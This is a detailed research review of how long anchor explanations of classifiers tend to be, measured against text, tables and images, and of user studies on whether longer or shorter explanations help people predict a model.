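They must have had the anchor lengths, because they tested their theory of linear classifiers by comparing each anchor A with the |A| words that the theory ranks highest. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, had made a similar comparison and also left out the lengths. They do report running times, which average 0.19 seconds for restaurant reviews, 3.8 for Yelp and 34 for film reviews from IMDB. The IMDB times have a standard deviation of 165 seconds, so a few searches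 took far longer than the rest. Long anchors could explain that, since the search adds one word per round, but so could long reviews, which have more candidates in each round.

Some indirect evidence suggests that anchors in long reviews are short. In an appendix, Lopardo and colleagues compare the released software with an exhaustive search, and report that the comparison took half an hour on restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on Yelp reviews. A 133-word review has about 12 million sets of four words and 320 million sets of five, so an exhaustive search can finish only if it starts with the smallest sets and soon finds one that passes. The Yelp reviews in that experiment therefore either had anchors of a few words or were much shorter than average. This argument doesn't apply to an eleven-word review, which has only 2,047 possible anchors, so a search can easily reach sets of six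 or more words.

### Near the decision boundary

Lopardo and colleagues deliberately varied anchor length in one set of experiments. They subtracted a growing amount S from the score of linear classifiers and ran the software 100 times on each of several reviews. As S grew, the score came closer to the point where the label flips, and the anchors needed more words to reach the threshold. The plots cover only the three highest-ranked words in each review, so they show that anchors lengthened but not whether any used more than half of the review.

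To see how large the effect can be, suppose a simple classifier labels an eleven-word review positive if enough of the words are present, no matter which. Requiring more words is equivalent to raising S. The table gives the shortest anchor at a precision of 0.95 when each word outside the anchor has a 50% chance of being removed.

| Words required | Words the review can lose | Shortest anchor | Share |
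|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 0.82 |

The anchor covers more than half of the 11-word review if losing five words (45%) is enough to flip the label. With the same kind of classifier, the anchor for a 133-word review covers more than half only if losing about 40 words (30%) is enough to flip it. A longer text therefore has to be closer to the decision boundary, relative to its length, for its anchor to cover more than half of it. Real classifiers usually have shorter anchors than these because they give some words much more weight than others.

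The nine-attribute anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues print comes from a table of census data. It explains a model's prediction that a man earns more than $50,000 a year, which the model gives a probability of only 0.57. The man is between 28 and 37, white, married, a high-school graduate and a blue-collar worker in the United States. The anchor fixes nine of his twelve attributes, a share of 0.75: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. It leaves out only that he works in the private sector, has no capital gains and works at most 40 hours a week.

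Ribeiro and colleagues see this anchor mainly as a sign that the man is near the decision boundary, and LIME's weights may be more useful here. But a reader can already see from the probability of 0.57 that the prediction is close, so the anchor is partly redundant even as a sign of that.

Some of the nine conditions also overlap. The anchor includes "married" and "male" as well as "husband", which already implies both. The extra conditions may be there because the method creates altered copies of a row by keeping the anchor's attributes and taking all the others from another row. A copy that fixes only "husband" could therefore describe an unmarried woman who is a husband. If such copies change the model's prediction, the anchor needs extra conditions to exclude them, even though those conditions give a reader no more information about real people.

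Ribeiro and colleagues expect long anchors for very rare classes and for cases near the decision boundary. The running times in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* loosely fit this. Its classifiers return "declined" when the score is near the boundary, and the anchor software treats this as a third label. On credit-card data, where 0.35% of cases are declined, explaining a declined case took about 170 times as long as explaining an answered one. On sonar data, where 71% are declined, it took a quarter as long. Declined cases were slower on six of the ten datasets and faster on four. Perhaps an anchor for a rare label needs more conditions because randomly altered copies of a case rarely get that label by chance.

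How often long anchors occur must then depend on how often a model makes predictions with low confidence. Lopardo and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on restaurant reviews and report no result for positive reviews that the network gave a probability below 0.85, apparently because there were none. Predictions with such high confidence will rarely need a long anchor, at least when the copies are made only by removing words.

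### Tables of data

Most of the example anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print for tables are short. "FICO score at most 649" is enough to predict a bad loan, and "United States, married, works more than 45 hours" is enough to predict a high income. The longest, for a prediction that a released prisoner will be rearrested, has five conditions. The anchors in their user study also had between one and five conditions.

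For larger samples they report precision and coverage instead of length. They generated an anchor for every case in a validation set, then used a separate test set to measure how often each anchor's prediction was right (precision) and what share of people it applied to (coverage). The table gives average precision followed by average coverage, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
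|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6 / 10.7 | 96.2 / 9.7 | 95.6 / 7.6 |
| Rearrest | 95.8 / 6.8 | 94.8 / 4.8 | 93.4 / 1.1 |
| Loans | 99.7 / 28.6 | 99.3 / 28.4 | 96.7 / 16.6 |

Two averages fall below the 0.95 threshold. This can happen because the search checks precision on altered copies, while these figures come from real people.

The experiment varied the dataset and the model but not the length of the anchors, so the table doesn't show what is gained or lost by making anchors longer. The threshold was the same throughout. The loan anchors have both the highest precision and the highest coverage, probably because a credit score alone determines many of those predictions. Measuring the trade-off between precision and coverage would require keeping the data and model the same, forcing the anchors to be longer or shorter, and seeing how both values change.

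A reader can't work out the lengths from the coverage either. If the conditions were independent, a coverage of 1.1% would correspond to six or seven conditions that each fitted half of the people, or about three that each fitted a quarter.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* reports anchor lengths for logistic regression. When the classifier gave an answer, anchors averaged 1.24 of 57 features on Spambase (a table of email statistics), 0.19 of 29 on the credit-card data, and 0.16 of 784 pixels on images of handwritten digits.

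The average anchor length also limits how many anchors can be long. On Spambase, an anchor that uses more than half of the features has at least 29 of them. If more than 4.3% of the anchors were that long, the average would exceed 1.24 even if all the others were empty. For credit cards the limit is 1.3%. On the digits, the classifier answered for 38 images, and the average implies that their anchors contained about six pixels in total, so none can have covered close to half of an image.

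Explanations of decision trees for the same email data are longer. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that strict explanations averaged 10 features, about 18% of the total, and that accepting a precision just above 0.95 reduced this to 5, about 9%. The difference from the anchors' 1.24 could come from the model, the choice of cases or the way of altering the data, so it doesn't show that the anchors were too short.

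### Long and short texts

The most direct evidence on text comes from *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025). They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on two tasks: judging whether an IMDB film review is positive, and judging how two short sentences from the SNLI dataset relate logically. The anchors averaged 1.12% of a review and 10% of a sentence pair.

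The gap is smaller when measured in words. In a 200-word review, 1.12% is about two words, and in a pair of sentences totalling 20 words, 10% is also two words. The share depends heavily on the length of the text, even when the anchors are about the same length.

By the same reasoning as for Spambase, fewer than 2.3% of the anchors for film reviews can have used more than half of the text. This is good support for "rarely", though not for "never". For the sentence pairs, the limit is a looser 20%, so a fair number of anchors could be long without contradicting the reported average.

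The search also timed out after ten minutes on 20% of the film reviews. The average probably covers only completed searches. If so, it could leave out many of the longest anchors, because a search that adds many words is slow, and the limit of 2.3% would apply only to the other 80% of reviews.

Some of these anchors may also be too short. Bassan and colleagues tested them separately by replacing every word outside the anchor with BERT's blank token, and the label stayed the same for only 40% of the film reviews. Another search method, SIS, found sets of words that averaged 23% of the review, and with these the label stayed the same for 98%. When they used random words instead of blanks, the figure was 89% for both methods, so SIS's extra words helped only in the test with blanks. For sentence pairs, the label stayed the same for 35% of the anchors with random words and 40% with blanks.

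Bassan and colleagues also trained versions of BERT that select a sufficient set of words as part of their output. When they trained these models against random replacements, the sets averaged 49.7% of a film review and 53.7% of a sentence pair, and kept the label for about 95% of the texts. Since the average for sentence pairs was 53.7%, some of those sets must have used more than half of the input.

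However, those models may have selected more words than necessary. They select every word they give a value of at least 0.5. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to keep explanations short, and the size settled at 50% of the image. According to them, the values hardly moved from their random starting points, which put about half of the pixels above the cut-off. They attribute the larger sets on text to the balance between reliability and brevity, but it is reasonable to suspect the cut-off too, because two averages are so close to 50%.

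### What replaces the missing words

Anchors also tend to be longer when the copies contain realistic words instead of placeholders. Lopardo and colleagues report this for 50 restaurant reviews, using BERT to fill the gaps, but they don't say how much longer the anchors were. They also report that the search was ten times slower.

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* gives anchors for one 14-word negative review, "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The model is a logistic regression throughout.

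| What replaces a free word | Anchor | Share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | flashy | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| A similar word | exercise, vapid | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| A similar word, favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| A language model, all gaps at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| A language model, one gap at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.21 | 0.96 |

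Replacing a word with a placeholder can only remove evidence, but replacing it with another word can add evidence for the other label. Several of the copies that the classifier labelled positive contain phrases such as "deeply enjoyable" and "highly imaginative", so more of the original negative words have to stay in place to outweigh them.

In the two versions that use a language model, the settings also stop the software from replacing "a", "but", "in" and "and", which make up five of the review's 14 words. Every copy therefore keeps at least those five words and the three in the anchor, or 57% of the review, although the anchor alone is only 21% of it. A reader who sees only the anchor would not know that the test kept more than half of the text.

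This is one review, and the search can return different anchors on different runs. Bassan and colleagues' averages show the same pattern. Replacing words with similar ones instead of placeholders raised the anchors' average share of the text from 10% to 18% for sentence pairs, but only from 1.12% to 1.16% for film reviews. Realistic replacement seems to lengthen anchors most in short texts, where they are already closer to half of the text.

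### Guarantees against every small change

A stricter standard can make an explanation cover the whole text. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, looked for the smallest set of words that, when held fixed, guarantees that a small neural network's label stays the same under any limited change to the other words. The network represents each word as a point in space, and the points for the other words may each move by up to a distance ε. For the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest such set is all ten words when ε is 0.1.

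The reported explanation lengths are 5 ± 5 words at ε = 0.01, 5.5 ± 4.5 at 0.05 and 7.5 ± 2.5 at 0.1. These look like averages with standard deviations, but they are probably the midpoints and half-widths of the ranges 0 to 10, 1 to 10 and 5 to 10 words. The running times in the same table also have spreads almost exactly as large as their values. If the lengths are ranges and the texts had ten words, as in a nearby example, every explanation at ε = 0.1 used at least half of the text and at least one used all of it.

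This guarantee covers points that don't correspond to any real word, so it may require more words than a reader would care about. La Malfa and colleagues also tested ordinary anchors against a different set of changes, a box drawn around the nearest words. For one type of network, the anchors had an average precision of 0.996 on short film reviews, but only 12.5% of them were guaranteed to keep the label. For another type, none were. They can repair such an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it safe, which would show how many extra words the guarantee requires, but they give only examples and no average length for the repaired anchors.

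### Images

Bassan and colleagues report that anchors cover an average of 9.0% of the image for handwritten digits, 20.9% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 20.3% for ImageNet (larger ones). With these averages, up to about 40% of the anchors for photographs could still cover more than half the image.

They also compared anchors with other methods by testing whether the label survived small changes that an attack chose in order to flip it. SIS kept 0.15% of each ImageNet image, and the label survived for 77% of images. Anchors kept 20% and the label survived for 89%, while a method that follows the model's gradients kept 79% and the label survived for 91%. An explanation can therefore cover most of an image because of the method that produced it, and be only slightly more reliable than one a quarter of the size.

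*VeriX* (2022) points out that anchors for images depend heavily on how well a program divides the picture into superpixels. It tested 100 anchors for digits and 100 for traffic signs by laying other images over the parts outside each anchor. After 1,000 such changes to each image, 37 of the digit anchors and 15 of the traffic-sign anchors were still robust. These figures don't show how many superpixels the anchors contain.

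Those numbers sound worse than they are. If "robust" means that none of the 1,000 changes altered the label, an anchor with a precision of exactly 0.95 would almost never pass, and an anchor would need a precision of about 0.9993 to have an even chance. Wang and colleagues' digit anchors had an average precision of 0.66 on realistic images, which is a more serious sign that anchors for images can be too short.

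### The measured figures together

A dash in the table means the source gives no figure. The last column gives the percentage of inputs whose label survived a separate test, and the tests differ between text and images.

| Input | Anchor length | Share | Precision | Passed a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, 11 words on average | – | – | – | – |
| Yelp reviews, 133 words on average | – | – | – | – |
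| One film review, 14 words | 1 to 3 | 7–21% | 0.95–1.00 | – |
| IMDB reviews, BERT | – | 1.1% | – | 40–89% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | – | 10% | – | 35–40% |
| One person in the income data | 9 | 75% | – | – |
| Income, rearrest and loan data | – | – | 0.93–0.997 | – |
| Spambase, logistic regression | 1.24 | 2.2% | – | – |
| Credit cards, logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.7% | – | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | – | 9.0% | – | 98% |
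| CIFAR-10 photographs | – | 20.9% | – | 86% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 20.3% | – | 89% |

The largest gap in the data for text is in short reviews, where six words can already be more than half of the document. An average for long film reviews and one 14-word example don't show how long anchors usually are in short reviews. Comparable figures for large language models also seem to be missing. Anchor shares for the restaurant reviews could be calculated without a new method, because Lopardo and colleagues' experiments already produce an anchor for each review, and a program only has to divide its length by the length of the review.

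## Experiments in which people predict a model from short and long explanations

Word counts can't show whether people learn from long anchors. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can predict a model from anchors known to use more than half of a text, so the evidence comes from experiments on short anchors and experiments that varied the length of other kinds of explanation.

### Short anchors

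Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME's weights in a test on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Students first looked through ten of a model's predictions without explanations and predicted its output for ten new cases. They then saw one explanation and predicted ten more cases, and saw a second explanation and predicted another ten. One model predicted income and another predicted rearrest, and each student had anchors for one of these and LIME for the other. A third model answered questions about two pictures. The researchers told students to predict only when they were very confident and let them answer "I don't know".

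Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, the percentage of cases students answered, and the average number of seconds per prediction.

| Shown | Income | Rearrest | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55 / 80 / 30 | 83 / 64 / 36 | 62 / 40 / 19 | 68 / 31 / 14 |
| One LIME explanation | 68 / 89 / 29 | 98 / 55 / 25 | 58 / 72 / 9 | 76 / 54 / 11 |
| One anchor | 100 / 43 / 13 | 98 / 25 / 14 | 93 / 32 / 5 | 99 / 27 / 4 |

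Ribeiro and colleagues call the first two figures human precision and perceived coverage. Both figures describe the students' answers and are different from the precision and coverage of an anchor.

Students with an anchor were nearly always right when they answered, and they were much faster than students with LIME, but they answered far fewer cases. Multiplying the share of cases answered by the share of those answers that were right gives the share of all cases predicted correctly. For income, this is 43% with an anchor, 61% with LIME and 44% with no explanation. Students also predicted a smaller share of cases correctly with anchors than with LIME on the other three tests. However, they made fewer mistakes with anchors. On income they made none, while students with LIME were wrong on 28% of all cases. A second anchor raised the share of income cases students answered from 43% to 62%,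 but only 87% of those answers were right.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The two who expected to do better with LIME were more precise with anchors.

The anchors in this study had between one and five terms. In the income data, each person had twelve attributes, so even a five-term anchor used less than half of them (42%). For the picture question "What animal is featured in this picture?", a five-word anchor would be 71% of the question. Some students may have used anchors that contained more than half of a question, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not report results by length. They also did not test the nine-attribute income anchor on readers.

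This way of scoring can make a nearly useless anchor look perfect. A student who had only the nine-attribute anchor would say "I don't know" to almost every new person and be right about the rare one who matched. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by requiring people to answer every time. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong in half, because otherwise people can do well by working out the true label and ignoring the model.

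In the experiment, 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, made 2,166 predictions. In one test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The inputs were single sentences from film reviews and rows of the income data.

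Without explanations, people were right 63% of the time on text and 71% on the table. The changes in percentage points, with 95% margins, were:

| Explanation | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Four kinds together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

The gains from anchors could be due to chance, but the margins of error are wide enough that anchors might also help a good deal. The last row gives some evidence about longer explanations. People who saw an anchor, LIME's weights, a similar example and a small edit that flips the label got no clear benefit from the extra material, although they rated this combination among the best. Ratings in general did not predict whether people later answered correctly, which is a reason not to settle the claim about long anchors by asking readers whether they find them meaningful.

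One of the failures shows how length would matter in such a test. The model labelled the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", and the label became negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help people predict the new label. If three of the eleven words had been changed at random, a one-word anchor would have remained intact 73% of the time and a six-word anchor 6% of the time, so a reader with a long anchor would rarely have had any basis for a prediction.

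Some people in the first test also found it hard to remember what they had learned, since they could not look back at the examples while predicting. A long anchor would presumably be harder to remember than a short one.

### Rationales from 10% to 50% of a review

Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the share of the text that an explanation uses. They took 100 film reviews that LimitedInk, their model trained to select a set number of words, had classified correctly. For each review they made five rationales, using 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. People saw only the rationale, with the rest of the review replaced by dots of random length, and guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative.

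People will guess better when they see more words, so for each length, other people saw a control made of random passages from the same review, with the same total number of words and about as many separate pieces. Nobody saw a review twice, because someone who saw it at several lengths would gradually have read most of it. 110 workers from an online labour market completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, or about 585 guesses for each length of rationale and each length of random text.

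At the 10% length, people were right 61% of the time with rationales and 63% with random text. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest rationales are not the best for human understanding. With 585 guesses on each side, the two-point difference is well within chance, so it doesn't show that these rationales were worse than random text. The paper reports a significant difference at this length (p = 0.02), but the test compares how often people chose each label, not how often they were right.

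People scored higher with the longer rationales. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The score for negative reviews combines the share of reviews people called negative that really were negative with the share of all negative reviews that they found. The score for positive reviews works the same way. At a length of 10%, the scores for negative reviews were 0.61 with rationales and 0.62 with random text.

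| Text shown | Negative, rationale | Negative, random | Positive, rationale | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Averaged over positive and negative reviews, the score for rationales rises from 0.71 when they contain 20% of the review to 0.77 at 30% and 0.81 at 40%, but only to 0.82 at 50%. Shen and colleagues suggest that readers have most of the information they need at about 40%, and note that most earlier work on the same reviews used 10% to 30%. The rationales helped mainly with negative reviews. People who saw random text correctly identified about 60% of them, whether they saw 10% or 50% of the review, while people who saw the 50% rationales identified 78%.

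This is good evidence that shorter explanations are not always better. It is much weaker evidence about explanations that use more than half of a document, partly because the longest ones tested used 50%. The other reason is that people could succeed without learning anything about the model. They had to guess the sentiment of a review from part of its text, and the model had classified every review correctly, so its label was always the true one. Someone who read the entire review, which is a trivial explanation, would probably do best.

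The comparison with random text partly corrects for this, but it can't be used at lengths far above one half, because at 100% the rationale and the random text are both the complete review and the rationale's advantage must be zero. When these scores are averaged, the advantage is 0.03 at 20%, 0.07 at 30%, 0.10 at 40% and 0.07 at 50%. The drop at 50% may be noise. A study with lengths of 60% to 90% would show where the decline begins, and there is no reason to expect it to begin at exactly half.

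The poor result at 10% may also be partly due to LimitedInk itself, because a very short explanation can work for this task if it contains the right words. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) reports a human evaluation in which 30 university students judged 50 IMDB film reviews after seeing only ten key words from each, or 5% of a 200-word review. They were right 90% of the time with words chosen by the paper's own method and 84% with words chosen by LIME. These figures leave out the cases that students called neutral, which were 8% for the paper's method and 19% for LIME. Counting those as failures lowers the scores to roughly 83% and 68%, which is still better than LimitedInk managed at 10%, though with different reviews and different people. LimitedInk's training favours unbroken phrases, and a single phrase from a long review may well describe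 the plot, while ten scattered words can all be words like "dull" and "superb".

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) combines the two designs. Workers label a text after seeing only its k most important words, for several values of k, and randomly chosen words serve as a baseline. The paper treats the average accuracy at each k as a measure of how difficult the task is at that k, which fits the view that showing more text simply makes the task easier.

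### Longer rules

Two related studies varied the length of an explanation without showing people more of the input. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people for six experiments about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens. The explanations were lists of rules, such as one saying that on a rainy weekend the alien wants vegetables. People checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Because the aliens were imaginary, people could not rely on prior knowledge.

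In the experiments on length, the list had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the time people needed in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medicine version, so they took about half a minute longer with ten lines than with two. Their ratings fell by about a point and a half on a ten-point scale.

The figures in Narayanan and colleagues' paper suggest that length affected accuracy more than the "little effect" they describe. The coefficients are −0.012 per line for food and −0.017 for medicine. The paper says these come from a logistic regression, which would make them tiny changes in the log-odds of a correct answer. Effects that small could not have produced the reported p-values (0.004 and 0.0001) with fewer than 90 people answering twelve questions each. The coefficients are almost certainly changes in the proportion of correct answers, in which case accuracy fell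 by about 9 percentage points for food and 14 for medicine between two lines and ten.

The follow-up by Lage, Chen and colleagues, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), did not find this drop. They recruited 900 people and added two tasks: predicting the recommendation from the rules, and deciding whether a change in the input would alter the answer. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. Each line added about one second to response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. People rated ten-line lists 0.4 points harder than two-line lists on a five-point scale.

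In both studies, the researchers asked people to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. In the follow-up's experiments on length, this exclusion removed more than half of those recruited. The remaining participants were careful and could take as long as they needed, and a list of ten rules mostly just slowed them down.

Koriche and colleagues cite both studies as showing the need for concise explanations, and set a limit on the number of features. The studies support the general point, since longer explanations were slower and less pleasant to use. They don't identify a length at which people stop understanding, because these effects grew gradually over the whole range of lengths.

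A long list of rules is also easier to use than a long anchor, because the reader can skip to the line that fits. Every word of an anchor has to be present, so the reader has to check them all. In these rules, people had to read in full only the list of recommended foods or drugs at the end of each line. In the follow-up, each extra term in that list added about two seconds. If that rate held for anchors, checking 60 scattered words would take two minutes, although the experiment only compared two terms with five.

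Neither study has anything corresponding to a share. The rules describe how the imaginary system works and are not a selection from an input.

### An explanation that uses every input

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested explanations that used more than half of the input. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight. Some people saw how much the model added or subtracted for each fact, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers picked apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed.

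People guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model, a share of 0.25, guessed most accurately by a wide margin. Those who saw the workings of the eight-fact model, a share of 1, did worse than the other three groups taken together, even though two of those groups saw no workings. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

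People can therefore predict a model less accurately with a complete explanation than with none. The researchers attribute this to information overload, and another result supports them. The model priced one apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high. People who saw the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the workings had distracted people from the number of bathrooms.

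These results are hard to apply to the claim about half a document because the share of the input used and the number of facts used rose together. The eight-fact explanation used the whole input, but people also had to multiply and add eight numbers in their heads. Using an anchor with eight conditions requires no arithmetic, only checking whether each condition is met. It also seems unlikely that the share itself made prediction harder. If an apartment were described by eighty facts, the same eight-number explanation would have a share of 0.1, and the sum would be just as hard.

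### Explanations from language models

Most experiments since 2024 have used language models that write prose explanations of their own output. These explanations vary in length, but they are not selections of words from the input, so they can't be measured by the share of the document they use. The most consistent finding is that extra explanation makes people more confident, whether or not they have learned anything.

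In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had models answer trivia and exam questions and explain the answers at three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. The 179 participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. Longer explanations raised these estimates even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people were right 36% of the time with no help, 42% with two kinds of structured data, and 39% when they also had a written explanation of those data. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but average confidence rose from 3.3 with no help to 3.8 with the data and 3.9 with the added explanation, and it rose even among people who were wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation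 made people rely more on a model's answer both when it was correct and when it was not.

Like the tests of anchors, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measured whether people could predict a model. It had 28 people predict a language model's answers to 700 follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time before seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and 63.4% afterwards, a gain of 14 questions, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The study did not vary the length of the explanations.

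Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, varied the amount of text that an explanation points to, but used a language model as the judge instead of people. The models being explained answered questions about a Wikipedia passage. Each explanation listed the one, two or three sentences, or single words, that had most influenced an answer, and the judge then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The judge could read the whole passage with or without the explanation, so a longer explanation revealed no more text. This avoids the main weakness of the LimitedInk study.

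The judge's predictions matched the model exactly 13.8 percentage points more often with a one-sentence explanation than with none, and 16.9 points more often with three sentences. Explanations of one or three single words hardly helped. Whether the explanation used words or sentences mattered much more than how many it used, which agrees with the argument that a reader can take in a connected passage more easily than the same number of scattered words. Three sentences would be more than half of a five-sentence passage, but the results are given by number of sentences, not by share of the passage.

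It isn't clear that people would behave like the judge. In the study with 28 people, a language model given the same yes-or-no questions agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Hong and Roth also tested whether an explanation is specific to the model that wrote it. They used one model's step-by-step reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit came from information about the passage and the question, and only a small part was specific to Llama 3. A rationale that lets people guess the sentiment of a film review could likewise be useful mainly for its information about the review, rather than about the model.

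Longer descriptions also helped a little in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which tests written descriptions of features, the patterns of activity inside a language model that researchers try to label. Accuracy on a ranking test was 57.3% when the instructions allowed 15 words, 58.9% when they allowed 30, and 60.2% when they allowed 60. The actual descriptions differed less in length than these limits, averaging 23, 29 and 35 words.

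In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants mostly disliked highlighted words and preferred a written explanation. They asked for more selective highlighting with less visual noise, and for notes on why particular words mattered. These preferences may not mean that they would have predicted the system better with fewer words marked, since ratings were a poor predictor of performance in Hase and Bansal's study.

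### An experiment that would settle the matter above one half

An experiment on long anchors would have to vary share and count separately, while keeping precision the same. Four groups of texts would be enough to start with:

| Words in the anchor | Words in the text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 600 | 0.10 |

If anchors are hard to learn from because they take up a large share of the text, people should gain little in the first and third groups. If the number of words is the cause, they should gain little in the third and fourth. The researchers could also add 60-word anchors in 130-word texts, a share of 0.46, to test whether anything changes at one half.

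All the anchors should have a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97. Under the coin-flipping rule, this is the only precision of at least 0.95 and below 1 that a six-word anchor in an eleven-word text can have, and anchors in longer texts would have to match it.

Every participant should see the complete text and the model's label, with the anchor marked for everyone except a control group. Showing the complete text would remove an advantage that longer rationales had in the LimitedInk study, where they gave people more to read. The anchor's usefulness would be measured by how much better people predict with it than without it, given the same text and the same new inputs. The control group is especially important for long anchors, because they tend to come from predictions near the decision boundary, which may be harder to anticipate with or without an explanation.

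Another group should see an equal number of randomly marked words. A fourth should see the free words marked instead, with a note that they make almost no difference as long as the rest stays the same. If the fourth group did better than the group shown the ordinary anchor when the share is 0.9, part of the problem with long anchors would be how software displays them.

The new inputs would be altered copies of the text. Some would keep the whole anchor and others only part of it, and the label should change in half of the copies. Some copies should break the anchor without changing the label. Otherwise people could score well by assuming that the label changes whenever an anchor word is missing, which an anchor does not imply. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the model should be wrong on half of the original texts, and people should have to answer every time. Afterwards, they could say whether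 they would rather have answered "I don't know", which would also give Ribeiro and colleagues' measures.

A separate round could use other documents. Almost none would contain all 60 words of a long anchor, so the gain should be close to zero for both 60-word groups. Combining these results with those from the altered copies would hide any difference due to the share of the document that the anchor uses.

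Suitable texts would be hard to find, because classifiers trained on long reviews seem to produce few 60-word anchors, and the software's search can add words that aren't needed. The researchers could first build a classifier that spreads its weight over many words, so that they know which anchors are necessary, and then repeat the test with a trained model and whatever long anchors they can find. Testing anchors with three necessary words and enough irrelevant ones to cover more than half of the text would show whether people predict worse because the anchors are long or because they are told that irrelevant words matter.

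The experiment would also have to be much larger than earlier ones. Hase and Bansal had 181 predictions for anchors on text, with a margin of error of about nine points. Reducing that to three points would take about ten times as many predictions, or 1,800 in each group, with 90 people making 20 each. The difference between two groups would then have a margin of error of about four points.

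## What studies of highlighting and human annotators add

Software usually shows an anchor by highlighting its words in the text. Lopardo and colleagues object to very long anchors partly because everything would then be highlighted. Psychologists have studied marked text since at least the 1950s, mostly by testing what people remember from it. More recently, researchers who build text classifiers have asked people to mark the words that justify a label, which shows how much of a text people choose as an explanation.

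### What people remember from marked text

In a typical experiment, one group reads a text with some words underlined, capitalised or coloured, another reads the same text unmarked, and both take a test on the content. Lorch (1989) reviewed these experiments in *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* and drew two firm conclusions. Marking helps people remember the marked content, as nine of the papers found. It usually doesn't help them remember the unmarked content, though two papers were exceptions, and in three papers they remembered that content worse.

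Several experiments found no benefit from marking, and Lorch noticed that they all marked a fairly large part of the text. The smallest share was 10% of the words, in texts of about 200 words, and the others ranged from 17% to 46%. One of these experiments was the first in a 1974 paper on highlighting by Fowler and Barker. Lorch's explanation is that marked words stand out less when there are more of them.

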